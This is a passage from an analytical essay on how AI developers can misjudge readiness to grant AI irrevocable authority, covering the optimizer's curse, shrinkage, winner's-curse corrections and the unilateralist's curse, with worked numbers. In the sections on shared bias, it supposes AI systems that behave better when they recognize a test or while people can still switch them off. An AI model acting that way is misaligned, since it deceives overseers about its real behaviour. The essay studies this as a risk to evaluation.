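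Karnofsky thought people usually couldn't write down a good prior. He trusted his intuition to combine experience from many kinds of cases better than an explicit formula could, though he admitted that "going with one's gut" can be an excuse for believing what one wants. He also opposed arbitrary discounts, such as cutting every estimate by 90 percent, because the right discount depends on how noisy the estimate is and how far it is from the prior.

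Christian Smith, who had worked on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, rejected much of this in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepted that shrinkage may be excellent for organizations with plenty of data on both their past estimates and the actual results. In other cases, he called it a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a seemingly simple one that is at least as hard. He argued that correcting an estimate is easy with a prior, but that nobody in these cases has the data to set one.

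He also argued that people can't escape this by treating all possibilities as equally likely, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". That objection applies to Bostrom's testing model, which gives seven levels of risk equal weight. He thought that anyone whose intuitions amounted to a prior could draw it and do the calculation. If they can't, he thought, they are using ordinary good judgment and shouldn't present it as a mathematical method. He recommended comparing several models, testing them where results come quickly, and learning more about the subject.

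He has a point about false precision, because putting an assumption into a formula doesn't make it better founded. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, showed how much a prior expectation can depend on the assumed spread. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved as typical of the best 5 percent of charities working on one disease. The prior expectation was about $4,500 per life if the middle 95 percent of those charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differed by a factor of only 10.

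But leaving an estimate unshrunk also implies a prior, an infinitely wide one on which a method 100 units better than waiting is as plausible as a method 1 unit better. That is implausible for alignment methods. Karnofsky is therefore right that a noisy, surprisingly good result calls for a discount, though, as Christian Smith points out, the exact size of the discount often has little justification.

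For a readiness judgment, the developer may not need to know the exact size. With a prior standard deviation of 1, method A is worth using only if the prior mean is above −0.5, and method B only if it is above −4.8. People who can't agree on a prior mean may still agree that it is above −4.8. If reasonable prior means fall on both sides of the break-even point, as they might for A, the developer has good reason to keep testing. Cutting A's error from 2 units to half a unit would take about sixteen times as many independent test cases. If A's estimate then stayed at 2.0, its corrected value would be 1.4, and the remaining disagreement about the prior would hardly matter.

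Relying on intuition is riskier here than in Karnofsky's setting, because a developer that has spent years and billions on a system has much more to gain from finding it ready than a charity evaluator has from overrating a particular charity. It would help to write down the prior, or at least the break-even point, before the results come in.

### Retesting the chosen option on fresh data

A developer can also do without a prior by testing the winning method again and using only the new result to estimate its value. The errors in the new test had no influence on the choice, so if that test is unbiased, its estimate is right on average for whichever method won.

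For the five methods that all have a V* of −1, the top estimate in the first round is above zero 58 percent of the time. A fresh test of the top-scoring method averages −1 and is above zero only 16 percent of the time. If the developer acts only when both results are positive, it acts wrongly about 9 percent of the time.

The protection holds only if the developer accepts the new result. If the developer responds to each failure by retesting the next-best method, at least one of the five will pass its fresh test 58 percent of the time. The second round then becomes another search for the highest score. A milder form of this problem occurred in Anthropic's automated-research experiment, when a previously fresh benchmark was used to choose among the leading methods.

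If new data is expensive, the developer can use part of the existing data to choose and the rest to estimate, but this makes the choice worse. Andrews and colleagues ran simulations based on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. Choosing the best site with half the data instead of all of it lowered the average earnings gain at the chosen site by $514, or more than a quarter.

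The trial shows that a disappointing retest needn't mean the first result was luck. At one site, San Jose, the programme appeared to raise earnings by more than $6,500 over the third and fourth years. When the US Department of Labor tried the San Jose model at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. But San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites in the first trial that correcting for the winner's curse changed its estimate by no more than $3, and the corrected estimate still predicted clear gains in the second trial.

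Andrews and colleagues concluded that the programme really had worked less well elsewhere, perhaps because San Jose had unusually close ties to local employers. They had to reconstruct the original error sizes, but moderate mistakes in doing so wouldn't change the conclusion. An alignment method could likewise do well on one model for reasons that don't carry over to the next. We can check for luck by retesting on the same model or a new one, but we need a new one to check whether the method transfers.

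### Corrections without a prior

Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that needs neither a prior nor new data. It uses the fact that the winner's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's. If method A wins with 2.0 and method B comes second with 1.2, A could have won only with an estimate above 1.2. The corrected estimate is the true value for which 2.0 would be the median of A's possible estimates above 1.2. With a standard error of 2 units, that value is about −0.9.

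Without using a prior, the method puts A even further below waiting than shrinkage did. The correction gets smaller as the gap between first and second place widens, and it almost disappears when the gap is large, as in San Jose. A was only 0.8 units ahead, less than half its own error, so its lead is weak evidence.

The correction makes the interval very wide. The usual 95 percent interval for A runs from about −1.9 to 5.9, and the corrected one runs from about −16.6 to 5.5. Andrews and colleagues generally recommend a hybrid, which also requires the true value to lie within a very cautious range around the original estimate. Here, that would raise the lower end of the interval to about −4. In their neighbourhood data, the average interval was 1.1 points wide without a correction, 3.6 with the hybrid and 21.5 with the full correction. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*,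 Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a newer correction of this kind that adds some randomness to the selection, and they suggest using it for top-ranked models on leaderboards.

These methods estimate a winner's value but don't determine which option should win. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows why the distinction matters. In the earlier example with true values of −1, 0 and +1, the winning estimate averaged 1.2, the chosen option's true value averaged 0.7, and the best option's true value was 1. The estimate exceeded the chosen option's value by 0.5 and the best option's by 0.2. The 0.3 difference between those gaps is the regret, the average value the developer lost by sometimes choosing the wrong option.

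In their simulations, uncorrected estimates were best for choosing among treatments with equally noisy results. For predicting how the chosen treatment would perform, using separate data to choose and to estimate worked better when the treatments were similar, and making no correction worked better when they differed greatly. They also warn that a correction can make an estimate so noisy that a manager can no longer tell whether the chosen treatment beats the existing default. In a readiness judgment, the default is to wait, and if a developer can't tell whether acting is better, its evidence is too weak for a step it can't reverse.

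The engineer and decision theorist Yakov Ben-Haim starts from the question of where the priors are supposed to come from. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, proposes choosing the option that can withstand the largest error and still be good enough:

robustness = (estimate − required value) / size of error

If the method only has to match waiting, the required value is zero. A's robustness is then 2 / 2 = 1 and B's is 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4, so B ranks higher, as it did after shrinkage. If the developer instead needed a gain of at least 1 unit, the ranking would reverse, with A at 0.5 and B at 0.4.

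Choosing the most robust method makes sense when a developer cares more about avoiding a bad result than about getting the best one. But it doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. If thirty methods are exactly as good as waiting and their estimates have typical errors of 1 unit, the top one will have a robustness of about 2 on average, just by luck. The developer still needs a prior to decide how much robustness is enough, because that depends on how many methods it tried and how good it expected them to be.

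### Bias that all the estimates share

All these corrections deal with random error, but they don't remove a bias that every estimate shares, such as the bias from systems behaving better when they recognize a test.

Suppose this raises every estimate by 1 unit. Without it, method B's estimate would have been 0.2 instead of 1.2, and its corrected value −0.04 instead of 0.76. Shrinkage removes only a fraction 1 − w of a shared bias, which is one fifth for B. As the developer adds test cases, the random error falls and w rises toward 1, so shrinkage removes even less of the bias. Careful testing made B the safer choice with respect to random error, but it does little to reduce a shared bias.

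The alternatives are no better at removing this bias. If the developer learns its prior from the candidates' own estimates, the bias raises the prior mean as well as the estimates. A new test of the same kind has the same bias. The correction for winners depends on the gap between the top two estimates. When the bias raises both by 1 unit, the gap stays the same, so the corrected value also rises by 1 unit. Without the bias, B's robustness would be 0.4 instead of 2.4.

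A shared bias can also distort comparisons between successive models. A new model might do about as well as its predecessor on alignment tests while showing more signs of evaluation awareness. If that awareness improved its behaviour during the tests, the similar scores could hide worse behaviour elsewhere. The signs alone wouldn't establish this, because a model can recognize a test and behave no differently.

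A developer that suspects a shared bias but doesn't know its size can include that uncertainty in the error. Suppose it thinks the bias could go either way, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Adding the variance of the bias to B's error variance lowers w from 0.8 to 0.44 and the corrected value from 0.76 to about −0.02. More tests of the same kind help only a little, because even with no random error, w can't rise above one half, and with a prior mean of −1 the action threshold can't fall below 1.

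To lower it further, the developer needs evidence about the bias itself. It could compare a system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, or make the tests harder to recognize. Ordinary use is limited evidence of how a system would behave with irrevocable authority, because a system that people can still switch off may have reasons to behave well that would disappear once they couldn't.

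## The unilateralist's curse among several developers

A developer can correct for much of the luck in its own testing by shrinking its estimates and retesting its chosen method. But other developers may also be able to act on a judgment that AI is ready. If any one of them can act for everybody, it takes only the most optimistic developer to go ahead, however much the others doubt that AI is ready.

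Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their cases, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and each decides separately whether to do so. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost 1 degree.

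All twenty nations may have wanted what was best for the world, and the one that acted may have differed from the others only in its estimate. When any nation can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate. As more nations make independent estimates, the highest tends to rise further above the truth, even though the average tends to get closer to it.

The same selection works in reverse when a step needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic member can block it. For both cases, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people would less often act alone or block others alone.

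### The chance that somebody acts wrongly

Suppose N developers are able to act, V* is below zero, and each developer acts if its own readiness estimate is above zero. Since an estimate is V* plus an error, a developer acts wrongly when its error is larger than −V*. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is smaller than x, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution function. Then

chance that one developer acts wrongly = 1 − F(−V*)

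If the errors are independent, the chance that all N developers wait is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, so

chance that at least one acts wrongly = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If errors are bell-shaped and V* is −1, each developer has an 84.1 percent chance of correctly waiting. The chance that all five wait is 0.841^5, or 42 percent, which leaves a 58 percent chance that at least one acts. The table shows results from the same formula for other cases. Its figures are calculated from these assumptions, not measured from real developers.

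| Developers able to act | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the chance that at least one actor takes the step approaches certainty as the number of actors grows, unless errors have an upper limit too small to make the step look good. Without such a limit, F(−V*), the chance that a single actor holds back, is less than 1. The chance that every actor holds back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself once for each additional actor, so it shrinks toward zero.

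The average loss is the size of V* times the chance that somebody acts. For five developers, it is 0.42 units when V* is −0.5, 0.58 when V* is −1 and 0.22 when V* is −2. With bell-shaped errors, the curse does the most damage when a step is moderately bad, because a terrible step will seldom look good to anyone. What counts as moderately bad depends on the size of the errors. If thinner evidence doubled the typical error, the chance that at least one of the five took a step at −1 would rise from 58 to 84 percent, which is the chance for a step at −0.5 with the original errors.

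In this calculation, the danger arises even though every developer wants the best outcome for everyone and every estimate is right on average. Optimism would add to the danger, but as with the optimizer's curse, it is a separate problem. A bias toward caution would reduce the danger, but adding developers would raise it again. If all five developers underestimated V* by half a unit, the chance of a wrong step at −1 would fall from 58 to 29 percent. With ten such developers, it would rise to 50 percent.

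The calculation assumes that each developer takes its own estimate at face value. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the formula but objects that people often forget this assumption. A more careful developer would also take into account that nobody else has acted.

### When each developer also picks its best method

The two curses can occur together. Suppose each of five developers compares five alignment methods, as in the earlier examples, and acts if its best-looking method seems better than waiting. Suppose also that all 25 methods have a V* of −1 and that their errors are independent. The chance that all 25 estimates fall below zero is 0.841^25, or about 1.3 percent. At least one developer therefore acts about 98.7 percent of the time, even though every method is worse than waiting.

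For comparison, the figure is 58 percent whether one developer uses five methods or five developers use one each. Only the total number of estimates matters here, so dividing the same search among more companies does not make it safer.

The highest of the 25 estimates averages about +0.97. A developer that acted on it would expect a gain almost as large as the loss it would actually cause.

Shrinkage helps but may not be enough. With the same prior as before, centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1 unit, shrinkage cuts one developer's chance of being misled by five such methods from 58 to 11 percent. With five developers, the chance that at least one is misled is still 44 percent.

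### Errors that developers share

These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent, which is unlikely. AI developers read the same research, and may use the same tests and train their systems in similar ways. A system that recognizes a shared test could mislead all of them. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues accept that real actors are likely to have overlapping information.

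Suppose half of the variance in each developer's error comes from a source that all the developers share and the other half is independent, so any two developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5. We can find the chance that at least one developer acts by calculating it for each value of the shared error and averaging over those values. The next table shows the results for a V* of −1.

| Developers able to act | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
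|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% |

For five developers, the chance falls from 58 to about 41 percent. In the example with 25 methods, it falls from 98.7 to about 69 percent if all the estimates have this correlation. Adding developers has less effect because each new one brings less new error. If the errors were identical, five developers would be no more likely than one to act wrongly.

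Correlation between developers' errors weakens the curse, but it doesn't make any one developer's estimate more accurate. It also makes their agreement weaker evidence that the system is ready. All five developers would wrongly judge the system ready about once in 10,000 cases if their errors were independent, but about once in 67 if the correlation were 0.5.

No one has measured how strongly developers' errors in estimating readiness are correlated, and the correlation probably varies with the kind of evidence. Developers that rely on published tests will share more errors than developers that rely on secret internal ones. With a few developers, the curse remains substantial unless the correlation is very high.

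### Whether one developer can decide for everyone

The formula applies to AI only if one developer's decision is enough to determine the outcome. Häggström (2025), a mathematician, first describes a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether to jump a bridge that is opening. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström then considers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Unlike the taxi driver, Altman does not ask the people who would share the risk.

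According to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It also describes a hypothetical future in which two companies trail the leader by only a month. If one developer were instead so far ahead that nobody else had a decision to make, N would be 1 and the unilateralist's curse would disappear.

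A lead of that size hardly reduces N. If waiting means another year of work, a rival one month behind will face the same choice long before that year is over. N should therefore count every developer that could act before the wait ends, which may be more than could act today.

Others might also be able to contain a system that one developer released too soon. Governments might shut it down, or other companies might use their own systems to limit the damage. This is a good reason to worry less about ordinary products, but a weak one once a system's authority is irrevocable.

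### Whether it matters who acts

Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value no matter who takes it. That may be roughly true of releasing sulphate particles, but AI developers can differ in how safe their systems are and what they would do with them.

The curse also occurs when the true values differ. Suppose they are −1.5, −1.25, −1, −0.75 and −0.5 for five developers. Multiplying their separate chances of waiting gives a 38 percent chance that all five wait, and so a 62 percent chance that at least one acts wrongly, slightly more than if all five values were −1. The differences help in one way, because the developer with the least harmful system is the most likely to act. Its chance of a positive estimate is 31 percent, compared with 7 percent for the developer with the most harmful one.

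A bigger difficulty is that developers may act because of what they believe about their rivals. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, each of which thinks it is the safer one. In the version where the winner takes everything, a player compares launching first with letting its rival do so:

gain from being first = (own chance of a safe launch × prize) − cost of launching + saviour premium

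saviour premium = loss from a catastrophe × (own chance of a safe launch − rival's chance)

If a developer thinks it is more likely than its rival to launch safely, it sees more reason to launch first the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose it puts its own chance of a safe launch at 90 percent and its rival's at 80 percent. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 50, the saviour premium is 5. Raising the loss to 500 raises the premium to 50.

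Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of several AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for staying at the frontier to gain influence over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Altman has presented a democratic, American-led system as protection against authoritarian ones. Tan summarizes their reasons briefly and doesn't establish how much those reasons affected any particular launch.

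Tan calls this the unilateralist's curse, but it works differently from the effect that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Their effect doesn't depend on what the actors think of one another, whereas in Tan's model two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. His comparison also assumes that the rival will launch if the developer doesn't, so launching first prevents nothing if both would otherwise wait.

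Beliefs about rivals can be mistaken. Bostrom and his coauthors discuss the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on an atomic bomb, so he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his coauthors say this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the American-led Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

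Developers make the curse worse when they wrongly think themselves safer than the others. If the true value were −1 and each of five developers raised its estimate by half a unit for this reason, the chance that at least one acted would rise from 58 to 84 percent.

### Motives and values

AI companies also want money, influence and prestige. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that the result no longer follows if the actors aren't all pursuing the common good. This is logically correct, because once developers have other aims, we can't use the formula to predict whether they will act too often or too rarely. A company afraid of lawsuits, for example, might wait when acting would be better for everyone.

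For a company in a close race, however, private interest is more likely to favour acting. A company that expected enough profit to launch on any estimate above −0.5 would be as likely to act wrongly as one that overestimated V* by half a unit. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that with enough competitors, firms in their model race even though success has a negative expected value. Selfishness therefore tends to make matters worse, though it calls for a different remedy. Better evidence helps a well-meaning developer that has made a mistake, but does little to restrain one that knows the risk and accepts it because others will suffer most of the harm.

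Well-meaning developers may also disagree about what is good. In their two papers, Bostrom and colleagues leave open how the common good depends on individual wellbeing, but they assume that all the actors have the same aim. Whether V* is positive can depend on whether future generations count, as Bostrom's work on timing illustrated.

Developers may also disagree about whom a powerful system should serve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a fear that the first country to develop superintelligence could dominate the others. An American and a Chinese developer might agree that a system would obey its owner, and each might see that as a reason to launch its own and to fear the other's. More safety testing wouldn't settle this disagreement, and could sharpen it by showing that the system would obey.

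When developers' values differ, no single V* is correct for all of them. Selection still affects the outcome, because the developer most likely to act is the one whose values and errors together most favour acting. Suppose that, because their values differ, the true value of acting varies among five developers around −1 with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and that their errors also have a standard deviation of 1 unit. The chance that at least one acts is then about 75 percent. Some of the developers who act would be making no mistake by their own standards, so calling every such launch an error would mean taking a side in the dispute over values.

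The unilateralist's curse is clearest when developers have similar aims and differ mainly about the evidence. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI's capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong, so even developers with the same aims have plenty to disagree about.

### Steps that nobody can undo

Irreversibility makes the curse worse but isn't necessary for it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that reversing a mistaken step uses up resources, that harm may occur before anyone notices it, and that actors who disagree may keep undoing each other's work.

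The curse is worse for irreversible steps partly because a developer that waits can still act later, but one that acts can't undo it. Suppose V* stays at −1 for three years and five developers each make a fresh, independent estimate every year. The chance that at least one acts wrongly in that time is about 93 percent, because any of the fifteen estimates could be too high. In practice the new estimates would draw on much of the old evidence, so the true figure would be lower. A year's work should also improve the systems, but if it doesn't, each new round of decisions adds some risk.

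Developers sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But when a step can't be undone, one developer's restraint protects everyone only if the others also hold back until the step is worth taking.

### Who is left to make the decision

The developers able to act are not a random sample of everyone who considered the matter. Some people may be unable to take a contested step only because they thought it was a bad idea years earlier and never developed the means. Bostrom and colleagues raise this point when they discuss who should vote on such a step.

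To see how much this could matter, suppose many organizations make an early estimate of V* for a step whose true V* is −1, and only those with an estimate above zero build the ability to take it. Years later they estimate V* again. Half the variance in each estimate's error comes from the organization's lasting outlook, which affects both estimates, and the other half comes from new errors each time.

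The organizations that remain will tend to be optimistic. Their later estimates average about −0.24 instead of −1, and each has a 39 percent chance of judging the step worthwhile, instead of 16 percent. If five of them remain and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 92 percent, compared with 58 percent for five organizations chosen at random.

The curse can also affect developers who entered the field because they feared AI, as Tan's examples suggest some did. They still had to believe that taking part would do more good than harm, while people who thought it would only speed up a dangerous race had reason to stay out. A founder can therefore be pessimistic about AI in general but too optimistic about AI in their own hands.

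This selection also makes agreement among developers less reassuring. If five leading companies all think a system is ready, the people who would have disagreed may have left the field long before.

### Whether lone action usually does good

*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* makes a more general objection, that people acting alone have often done great good, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. It adds that loyalty, punishment and the habit of conforming already hold people back from acting alone, so a further push toward conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much important progress came from people their contemporaries opposed. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse could have done good overall by offsetting excessive deference.

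Thomas Austin's introduction of rabbits to Australia in 1859 is an example of the unilateralist's curse. He imported a dozen or two, believing that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have brought in wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied until they had destroyed large areas of farmland.

Listing cases on either side can't settle whether several possible actors are better than one, but the formula shows that the answer depends partly on how many steps are good. Having several possible actors helps when a step is good. If V* is +1, a single developer will wrongly wait 16 percent of the time, while five developers acting independently will all wait only about once in 10,000 cases. If every step is worth either +1 or −1, the five do better on average than one developer only when more than about 73 percent of the steps are good.

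In many areas of science and business, the share of good steps may well be that high, or failures may do much less harm than successes do good. This is less plausible when an AI system is given authority on the first day that somebody thinks it is ready. If safety work is still reducing the risk quickly, most early dates will be worse than later ones. Commenters on the post also argue that modern technology differs from most historical examples because its effects can be global and permanent.

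### Armstrong's reply about institutions

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, accepts the argument of Bostrom and colleagues but doubts that it matters in most of life. He argues that societies have already built institutions that contain the problem. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to start cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world. International negotiations are slow, but they make governments share information and compare their estimates before anyone acts.

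Armstrong also gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug and flags possible side effects. Other researchers are running similar searches, so the one who goes ahead may be the most optimistic. He says the researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on anyway, because the many later stages of testing exist to find side effects and stopping so early would waste a possible cure. Similarly, a market can benefit from overconfident founders even if most of their companies fail.

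The first of his three exceptions is tail risks, or small chances of extreme harm. Such disasters are too rare for societies to learn from, and he thinks the usual scientific reviews were poorly suited to research that altered flu viruses. With so little data, assessments depend heavily on each person's model, so estimates differ widely and the curse gets stronger.

Poorly regulated areas are another exception. When companies added lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments had no effective way of catching the harm, so the designers needed to be much more careful themselves. The last exception is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance. Armstrong worries most about large companies, which can supply a product to a great many people at once. If the product becomes popular, a government may be unable to remove it even if it harms many others.

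In 2016 he thought that AI did not yet meet all three conditions but would in the future, and he called future AI a "simultaneous under-regulated tail risk new technology". His condition about regulation is the most open to change, because governments can pass laws before a dangerous system exists. But Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win the race, so effective restraint is far from assured.

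Armstrong's drug example also suggests that caution matters most in AI when no one can catch a mistake at a later stage, as when a developer is about to grant an AI irrevocable authority. A researcher who proposes an unproven alignment method is more like the one who passes a possible drug on for further testing, since others can still test the method and reject it.

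## What a developer should infer from being the first to act

A developer about to act alone should ask why nobody else has acted. The others may have judged the step harmful, or they may have been unable to take it. Oil companies face a similar question when they win an auction, because winning means every rival bid less.

### The winner's curse in oil auctions

The US government has sold offshore oil drilling rights by sealed bid since 1954. At one sale, the oil company Arco won everything it bid on, which strained its budget for a couple of years. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco employees Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell had the job of preventing a repeat. Their 1971 paper introduced the term "winner's curse".

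They argued that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates may be right on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the ones it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* supports this claim with a mathematical model and extends it well beyond oil. Thaler (1988) suggests demonstrating the effect by auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, but the winning bid will be above it.

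Suppose five companies bid for a tract worth $10 million, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of about $2 million. The highest of the five estimates will average about $12.3 million, which is 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. If every company bids its own estimate, the winner loses about $2.3 million on average.

Companies can correct for this through bid shading, which means basing a bid on what the tract is worth given that the bid has won. If the companies have no useful prior about the tract, each should subtract $2.3 million from its estimate before bidding. The company with the highest estimate still wins, but it now pays about $10 million on average, so it must bid even lower if it wants a profit. With nine rivals instead of four, the deduction should be about $3.1 million, because having the highest of ten estimates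 is a stronger sign of error.

The company makes this deduction before it knows whether it has won. It doesn't need to see the other bids, because its own bid has no effect unless it wins.

### Supposing that everyone else would wait

A similar argument applies to a readiness judgment. If another developer is going to act anyway, and the result is the same whoever acts, then a developer's own choice changes nothing. Its choice matters only in the decisive case, when nobody else acts:

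gain from acting = chance that nobody else acts × average V* if nobody else acts

Both terms on the right take the developer's own estimate into account. The first can't be negative, so whether acting is worthwhile depends only on the second. The developer should therefore estimate V* assuming that all the others have judged against acting, even if it doesn't know what they think.

Suppose two developers share a normal prior for V* with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1. One gets an estimate of +0.6. Shrinkage halves this to +0.3, which still favours acting. But if the other developer acts on any estimate above zero, the first developer's decision matters only when the other's estimate is below zero. Given that, the expected value of acting falls to about −0.09, so the first developer should wait.

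The best action threshold against a rival this simple is about 0.84. But the rival can reason in the same way. If it also adopted a threshold of 0.84, it would wait even on a moderately good estimate, so its failure to act would be weaker evidence. The best reply would then be a threshold of about 0.41, and the best reply to 0.41 is about 0.6. Successive replies converge on 0.54, where neither developer would gain by changing its threshold alone.

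Bostrom and colleagues give this figure, along with a threshold of 1 for four actors. A single actor should use a threshold of zero. All these thresholds satisfy the same condition:

average V*, given one estimate exactly at the threshold and all the others below it = 0

With two developers, an estimate of 0.54 shrinks to 0.27, then falls to zero when the developer learns that the other's estimate is below 0.54. With four, an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, then falls to zero when the developer learns that the other three estimates are below 1.

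The next table adds the threshold for five developers and shows how often each group makes a mistake. The last three columns assume that V* is −1 for the harmful step and +1 for the good one.

| Developers able to act | Best shared threshold | Harmful step taken if all use zero | Harmful step taken at best threshold | Good step missed at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
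| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 58% | 8% | 5% |

With the best threshold, extra developers make both kinds of mistake less likely, because the group acts only on strong evidence and has more chances to find it.

Shrinkage can't replace this correction. With a prior mean of zero, it multiplies each estimate by a number between 0 and 1, so positive estimates stay positive and the developer acts in the same cases as before. A pessimistic prior raises the threshold but still leaves out what the others' inaction implies. If the prior mean is −1, shrinkage alone gives each developer a threshold of 1, and at least one of five developers takes a harmful step whose true value is −1 about 11 percent of the time. Accounting for the others' inaction raises the threshold to about 1.6 and cuts that chance to about 2 percent.

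The correction should be smaller when the developers' errors are correlated. If half the variance in each error comes from a shared source, the threshold for two developers falls from 0.54 to about 0.39, because a second estimate based on much of the same evidence adds less information. A shared error can still mislead both developers, so the lower threshold doesn't mean acting is safer.

One careful developer can do little if the others are careless. If four out of five developers act on any estimate above zero, the fifth can lower the chance of a wrong step when the true value is −1 only from 58 to 50 percent, even if it never acts.

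Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually carry out this reasoning in full. An actor needs to know roughly how many others there are, how noisy their estimates are and how they will decide. People have limited ability to calculate, and the value of a real action is seldom a single number that everyone can compare. But a developer could apply the idea roughly, without working out a threshold, by asking whether it would still think its system was ready after hearing that four competent rivals had examined the same question and decided to wait.

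### What juries have in common with developers

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applies the same reasoning to jurors who vote strategically when conviction requires a unanimous vote. Because a single vote can acquit, a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately thinks the defendant is innocent may then conclude that the others must have seen something convincing, and vote to convict as well.

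A developer that can act alone is like a juror who can acquit alone. Suppose a step is equally likely beforehand to be good or harmful, and a good step gains as much as a harmful one loses. Each of 15 developers privately receives a favourable or unfavourable signal that is right 75 percent of the time. The signals are independent, and the developers can't talk to one another.

We can first suppose that each developer follows its own signal and acts whenever it is favourable. In the decisive case, one developer has a favourable signal and the other 14 must have unfavourable ones. Each unfavourable signal is three times as likely if the step is harmful, while the single favourable one is three times as likely if it is good. The odds that the step is good are therefore

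3 × (1/3)^14 = 1 to about 1.6 million

A developer that understood this would never act on its own favourable signal. So it isn't an equilibrium for developers to each follow their own signal, because at least one could improve the expected result by changing course alone.

Universal waiting isn't an equilibrium either. If developers wait whatever their signals, their waiting carries no information. A developer with a favourable signal can then rely on it and should act, because the step has a 75 percent chance of being good.

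The symmetric equilibrium, in which all the developers behave alike, lies between the two. A developer with an unfavourable signal waits, and one with a favourable signal acts with some probability q. Another developer then waits with probability 1 − 0.75q if the step is good, and 1 − 0.25q if it is harmful. For a developer to be willing to do either, the step must have exactly even odds in the decisive case:

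3 × [(1 − 0.75q) / (1 − 0.25q)]^14 = 1

The solution is a q of about 0.15, so a developer who gets a favourable signal acts on it about 15 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 developers still takes a harmful step about 43 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent if they all followed their signals.

The table gives the results for groups of different sizes. The last column shows how often a majority vote would be wrong if every developer reported its signal honestly.

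| Developers | Chance of acting on a favourable signal | Harmful step taken | Good step missed | Majority vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 70% | 44% | 11% | 16% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 10% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% | 1.7% |

As the number of developers grows, the chance that they take a harmful step no longer approaches 100 percent, but levels off at about 42 percent. However, they use their combined evidence poorly. Fifteen developers acting separately make the wrong choice about 30 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent for a single developer. A vote of the same 15 would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. The group also misses good steps more often as it grows from three developers to 15. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find the equivalent for juries, where the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the size of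 the jury.

This result is gloomier than the one for thresholds, where extra developers reduced both kinds of mistake, because the two models assume different kinds of evidence. With bell-shaped errors, a developer sometimes gets a very high estimate, and a high threshold lets it act on that estimate and ignore weaker ones. In the jury model, all favourable signals are equally strong, so the developers have no better way to hold back than acting at random. Real evidence of readiness varies in strength, so the threshold model is more realistic in this respect. A developer whose tests could only return a pass or a fail would be closer to the jury model.

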